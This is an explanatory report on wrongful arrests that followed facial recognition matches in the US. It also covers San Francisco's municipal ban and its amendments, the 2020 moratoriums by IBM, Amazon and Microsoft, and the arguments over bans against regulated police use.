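The department's earlier rules were less strict. Its statement in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) says that after Williams's arrest it created a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. In February 2023, with such a policy in place, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Extra reviewers add little protection if they all compare the same two faces. The 2024 rules are better mainly because they require other kinds of evidence, such as phone records or DNA.

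### The argument that a match is only a lead

Police officials usually defend facial recognition by pointing out that officers are allowed to use it to generate leads but not to decide whom to arrest. The Marshall Project (2023) attributes this argument to Craig among others. The argument has some merit. Police also follow up anonymous tips, many of which are wrong, and a false lead does little harm if an officer checks it and finds that the person was at work. The Randolph case shows that investigators can treat a search result roughly like such a tip.

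Police have often failed to check the software's matches. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people on the basis of facial recognition matches, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime and in most cases against the departments' own policies. Press concludes in *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?* that a face search too often makes up nearly the whole investigation. In one case Press describes, a slender man whose cap and hood partly hid his face attacked a Maryland bus driver, and police jailed the wrong man, Alonzo Sawyer, for nine days.

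The Lipps case, which came to light in March 2026, shows how little had changed in some places. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. After the search returned Lipps as a possible match, a detective compared the bank's pictures with her license and social media photographs and decided that her face, build and hair matched. This comparison relied on the same resemblance that had produced the lead, though the detective may have taken it as corroboration.

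US marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025. She spent more than three months in jail there before officers took her to North Dakota, and the police did not interview her until December. Her lawyer obtained bank records showing that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case on Christmas Eve. Police could have looked for such records before asking for a warrant. Detroit's rules would have prevented the search, since bank fraud is not a violent crime, but they do not apply in Fargo.

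### Counting wrongful arrests

There is no official national count of wrongful arrests after false matches, and the published totals cover different things:

- In February 2024 the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications in the United States. Six of the seven people were Black.
- In June 2024 the ACLU of Michigan counted three wrongful arrests in Detroit alone, all of Black people. These were Williams, Woodruff and Michael Oliver.
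- In January 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide, including two that had not been public before.

Cases reported since then, including those of Lipps and of Trevis Williams, a New York man arrested in 2025, bring the known total to at least ten. Lipps is white, unlike most of the others. Two of Detroit's three cases are linked by a detective. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* shows that Oliver also sued Bussa, the detective in Robert Williams's case.

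These numbers are small beside the nearly one million searches Clearview said in 2023 it had run for American police, but dividing one by the other would not give an error rate. Many searches lead to no arrest, other companies run searches too, and cases become known only when someone discovers both the mistake and the use of the software, which police have often not disclosed. Mayor, the ACLU lawyer, told ABC News that people charged after a face search and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. An innocent person who pleads guilty would probably not appear in any of these counts.

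## City bans, company pauses and Morrison's case for regulation

Detroit tightened its rules only after its police had arrested the wrong people. San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, eight months before the arrest of Robert Williams. Its police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, so the ban only prevented them from using it in the future, which they might have wanted to do. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their own sales of the technology. The ban and the companies' promises left most of the market unrestricted.

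### San Francisco's ordinance

The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, first approved the ban by 8 votes to 1 on 14 May 2019. An amended version passed by 10 votes to 1 on 4 June and became law without the mayor's signature. American City & County's *San Francisco becomes first city to ban municipal use of facial recognition* cites Vox's report on the May vote.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) made it unlawful for city officials, departments, boards and commissions to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information obtained from it. Without the part about information, police could have avoided the ban by asking another force to run the search. Departments needed the supervisors to approve a written policy for other surveillance tools, such as license plate readers.

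The ordinance had several exceptions:

- The ban did not apply to federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.
- The district attorney and the sheriff could exempt a particular tool by certifying in writing that they needed it for an investigation or prosecution and that the ordinance would obstruct their work.
- A department that received a match without asking for one did not break the law, provided it recorded this in its annual surveillance report.
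- In an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, a department could use surveillance technology for up to seven days without following the usual rules. The text does not make clear whether this overrode the ban on facial recognition.

MIT Technology Review pointed out that private companies could still use the technology in the city. Anyone could sue the city to enforce the ordinance, after giving the city 30 days to correct the violation.

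*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reports that Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the ordinance, expected to amend it later. The ordinance defined facial recognition to include verifying someone's identity as well as discovering it, so the ban also covered the one-to-one matching that unlocks a phone. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors first amended the ordinance within months, voting unanimously in December 2019 to let departments keep devices with built-in facial recognition if they needed the device for other reasons, could not delete the feature and did not use it. From then on, only people affected by an uncorrected violation could sue.

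The amendment also limited the ban to facial recognition on "City-issued" software and devices. Read literally, that might let an officer request a match from another agency's software, but the ordinance still excuses a department for receiving a match only if it did not request one. That condition would be pointless if requests were legal.

Voters loosened the wider oversight system in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. Under the amended San Francisco Administrative Code, police may use a new surveillance tool for a year before submitting a policy for approval, and may continue after that unless the supervisors vote to reject the policy. The measure left the facial recognition ban in place but allowed police cameras and drones to be exempt from the whole chapter that contains it, so it is unclear whether police could add facial recognition to them.

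In December 2024 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors reduced the surveillance paperwork for city departments but left the ban unchanged. Departments now write their own surveillance policies, which a city technology committee used to do. After their first report, they file one every two years, and they no longer have to describe how often they share surveillance data with outside bodies.

Pressure to loosen the system continued in 2026. In July the supervisors were due to consider a large bill that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology, according to *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026). By November, *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) described a reversal in the city's policy.

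### Searches by other agencies

A city cannot ban a federal agency from using facial recognition, even within city limits. ICE officers can scan someone's face with Mobile Fortify in San Francisco as they can anywhere else. A city also has no authority over a neighboring town's police. It can only bar its own officers from asking for or accepting outside help.

That rule is hard to enforce. In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban. A police spokesperson said the requests broke the ordinance, but the city did not penalize the department. The department lists an addendum on facial recognition use to its 2022 surveillance report, so at least some record of such use reached the public.

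The failure in New Orleans was worse. The city banned facial recognition in 2020, then in 2022 allowed police to request searches of still images in violent crime cases. In May 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that a private camera network, using software the police did not own, had been scanning faces on the street and automatically alerting officers when it recognized someone on a watch list.

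City bans still have some use despite these cases. Five requests in about five years is very few for a large police force, and Detroit's police ran far more searches when they were free to do so. A ban also gives a defense lawyer or journalist a clear rule to check police conduct against. But enforcing it depends on someone discovering the violation, and San Francisco has since reduced what departments must report about sharing data.

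### The three company promises

EPIC's *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance* (2020) and Michigan Public (2020) show how different the companies' promises were, though headlines, including Vox's *Big Tech Companies Back Away From Selling Facial Recognition to Police* (2020), tended to group them together.

| Company | Product | Customers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | All | No end date |
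| Amazon, 10 June | Rekognition | Police, with some exceptions | One year, to give Congress time to pass a law |
| Microsoft, 11 June | Its facial recognition software | US police | Until there is a national law |

IBM's promise sounds the broadest, since it applied to every customer. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company opposed using facial recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling, AI Business reported. But the promise covered only "general purpose" technology, which left IBM free to build systems for individual customers. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to develop a biometrics system for the British government, including facial recognition for police and immigration officials. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise. That may be true, but few people who read the 2020 announcement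 would have expected IBM to sign such a contract.

Amazon's moratorium covered direct sales to police. Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* lists organizations that could keep using Rekognition, including Marinus Analytics, a company that gives police tools for finding trafficking victims. Amazon also had little idea how much its moratorium would change. ETCentric's *Big Tech Companies Pull Back on Facial Recognition Products* reports that Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, said the company did not know how many police departments used the software or how they used it.

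In May 2021, weeks before the one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" (Common Dreams, 2021). It gave no reason. Amazon's cloud service terms still included the moratorium in 2025, but it applied only to police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing people. The Justice Department has disclosed that the FBI planned to use Rekognition to find weapons, explosives and nudity in images it had lawfully obtained. The disclosure does not describe face searches, so it is not evidence that Amazon broke its commitment.

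Microsoft gave up the least business. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had not been selling facial recognition to police. Emails the ACLU released soon afterwards showed that it had tried to sell the technology to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration between 2017 and 2019. Microsoft later wrote a ban on its use by US police departments into the rules for its cloud software. Congress has not passed the law that Smith set as a condition for selling to police.

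All three companies left a market where other suppliers were already well established. ETCentric's summary of the Vox article names Vigilant Solutions and NEC as companies that might fill the gap. Police could also still use Clearview and DataWorks Plus, the contractor in the Williams case. Smith warned that if every responsible company withdrew, the market would belong to those "not prepared to take a stand". His warning suited a company that wanted to keep its options open, but it was largely right. Police searches continued, and Clearview's database and federal contracts grew.

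The promises may have affected opinion more than the supply of the technology. Vox saw them as a sign that public acceptance was shifting, and they put pressure on Congress while it was debating police reform. But some campaigners called Amazon's moratorium a "public relations stunt", according to Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*. Others suspected that the companies wanted a weak federal law that would spare them from various stricter state laws.

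### Morrison on consent and privacy law

*2020 Was the Year People Gave Up On Privacy* (Morrison, 2021), an essay from about the end of 2020 that a blog reposted on 2 January 2021, briefly discusses the moratoriums. Morrison wrote that police abuses during the summer had drawn attention to facial recognition, that some companies had stopped working with police, and that it "remains to be seen" how long they would hold off. She added that some cities and states had acted, while federal proposals had gone nowhere. The essay is mainly about what happened to privacy when the pandemic moved work, school and shopping online.

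The essay begins with Morrison's own behavior. As a privacy reporter, she normally tried to avoid services that collected her data, but during lockdown she used delivery apps, held therapy sessions over FaceTime and put a camera in her apartment. She presented some of this as voluntary. She bought the camera after a break-in scare, and she admitted that familiarity had made her more complacent. She wrote that she would happily comply if a shady data broker could end the pandemic by tracking her.

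But Morrison also argued that many people had lost any real choice, and that some who would not previously have traded their privacy for these services now had to. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, gave her the example of a school district that requires Google Classroom. A parent can hardly negotiate with Google, and refusing would mean taking a child out of class. People in that position may agree to a company's terms without finding them acceptable.

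Morrison also noticed that people were inconsistent about giving up privacy. She called it ironic that most Americans resisted contact tracing, which could have slowed the disease, while giving far more data to shops and apps. This suggests that people's choices depend more on who is asking and what they get in return than on a settled view of how much privacy they want.

Morrison had little faith in company promises. Zoom had falsely claimed to offer end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from accessing users' calls. She described the federal penalty as a slap on the wrist. Apple and Google banned apps containing one location broker's tracking code after a scandal over a Muslim prayer app, but left other companies' trackers alone. She concluded that users could only hope companies would respect their privacy, despite "overwhelming evidence that they don't". Amazon's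 moratorium is a partial counterexample, since it lasted well beyond the year first promised, but her broader point still applies because Amazon can end it whenever it likes.

Morrison treated state laws as progress. She wrote that California had done what the federal government could not, first with a privacy law that took effect in January 2020 and then with a stronger one that voters approved that November. The second law created an agency to investigate violations. Senator Ron Wyden told her that more state laws would increase demand for a federal one from both businesses and consumers. By 2025, about 20 states had general privacy laws, but Congress had still not passed one.

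Morrison worried that a fight over Section 230 would push privacy aside. She was more hopeful about antitrust suits against Facebook and Google, which might let people move to companies with better privacy policies. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cautioned her that the suits could not replace a privacy law.

Morrison ended the essay hoping that government will protect privacy rights "before they're gone forever". She therefore favored legal protection over self-regulation, and she focused on a general federal privacy law. She did not call for a ban or moratorium on facial recognition in the essay or in her August 2021 article on police data. She also did not say in the essay whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, let individuals sue or restrict the police.

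Her argument about consent is even stronger for scraped photographs than for video calls. People in Clearview's database had no terms to refuse and got nothing in return, whereas Zoom's users at least got to see their relatives. A privacy law requiring consent for faceprints could cut off Clearview's supply of them, as BIPA partly did in Illinois.

It would not have helped Robert Williams, though, because the gallery in his case belonged to the state, not a company. Preventing his arrest would have required rules for the police, which a law about companies and consumers might not contain.

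### Ban, moratorium or regulated use

Campaigners for San Francisco's ban raised objections that would apply even if the technology made no false matches. Their coalition said in the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* that face surveillance was incompatible with a healthy democracy because it would greatly expand the government's power to track people. Mehrotra reported that Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner who supported the ordinance, feared the technology becoming too good. Joy Buolamwini, whose research had exposed higher error rates for darker-skinned women, said in an NPR report carried by KUNC (2020) that even with flawless software, protesters could be punished for speaking out simply because their faces were visible.

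If they are right, better accuracy makes the problem worse, and no testing standard can solve it. The case of Derrick Ingram, whom New York police correctly identified after a protest, supports their view. Company moratoriums do not satisfy them. When Amazon extended its moratorium, Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU (2021) said that the threats from police use were the same as a year earlier, and Fight for the Future called for a federal ban.

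Opponents of San Francisco's ban thought it would block useful police work. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the city would be "frozen in time with outdated technology". He dismissed comparisons with China because Americans have strong constitutional protections. Those protections did not work well for Williams. A magistrate approved his arrest warrant based on a misleading request.

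Matthew Feeney of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, offered a more detailed alternative. According to a copy of an article kept by Cato, he would prohibit real-time scanning and limit galleries to people wanted for violent crimes. Under that rule, neither Williams nor Angela Lipps would have been in the gallery, so a search could not have returned them. The rule would also prevent police from identifying a first-time offender, one of their main reasons for wanting large galleries. Most police officials who support regulated use would keep the large galleries and treat each match as a lead.

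A moratorium is a compromise between these positions. According to the BBC, Joel Engardio of Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, agreed in 2019 that police should not yet use the technology but wanted to "keep the door open" for when it improved. His argument works if the main problem is error, since error rates can fall, but it does not address Hofer's or Buolamwini's arguments. Engardio later became a supervisor and voted for the December 2024 changes, which reduced oversight but kept the ban.

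Security technologist Bruce Schneier objected to bans for a different reason. In a *New York Times* essay in January 2020, he argued that bans focus on one way of identifying people and miss the larger system. Companies and governments can also recognize someone by a phone's signals, a license plate or a way of walking. They then combine that identity with other data, often from brokers, and use the result to treat people differently. If a city bans only facial recognition, they can keep tracking people by other means. Schneier wanted rules for all three steps, including the trade in personal data.

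Morrison's article on police data gives his objection some support, because most of the methods it describes do not involve faces. But people can avoid some of this tracking by leaving a phone at home or taking the bus, while they cannot easily hide their faces in public. Police can also use a face to identify someone from an old photograph taken by a stranger. A ban on facial recognition can therefore protect people from a kind of surveillance that a general rule might take years to cover, even if the ban leaves other kinds of tracking untouched.

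### State and federal law

Congress has passed no law specifically limiting how police use facial recognition. The police reform bill that Democrats introduced in June 2020 would have restricted federal officers and banned the use of facial recognition with body cameras, according to Michigan Public. The House passed it that month and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did.

States have done more. By the end of 2024, 15 of them had laws limiting police use of facial recognition, according to a February 2025 article by Stateline, a news service that covers state policy. Montana and Utah generally require a warrant. Maryland restricts searches to certain serious crimes and does not let police arrest someone based on a match alone. Other states require police to tell defendants about a search, which makes false matches easier to discover and challenge.

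Some governments have also loosened their bans. Virginia almost entirely barred local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it under conditions a year later. In states without a state law on police use, the limits on a search depend on the city or the police department's own policy.
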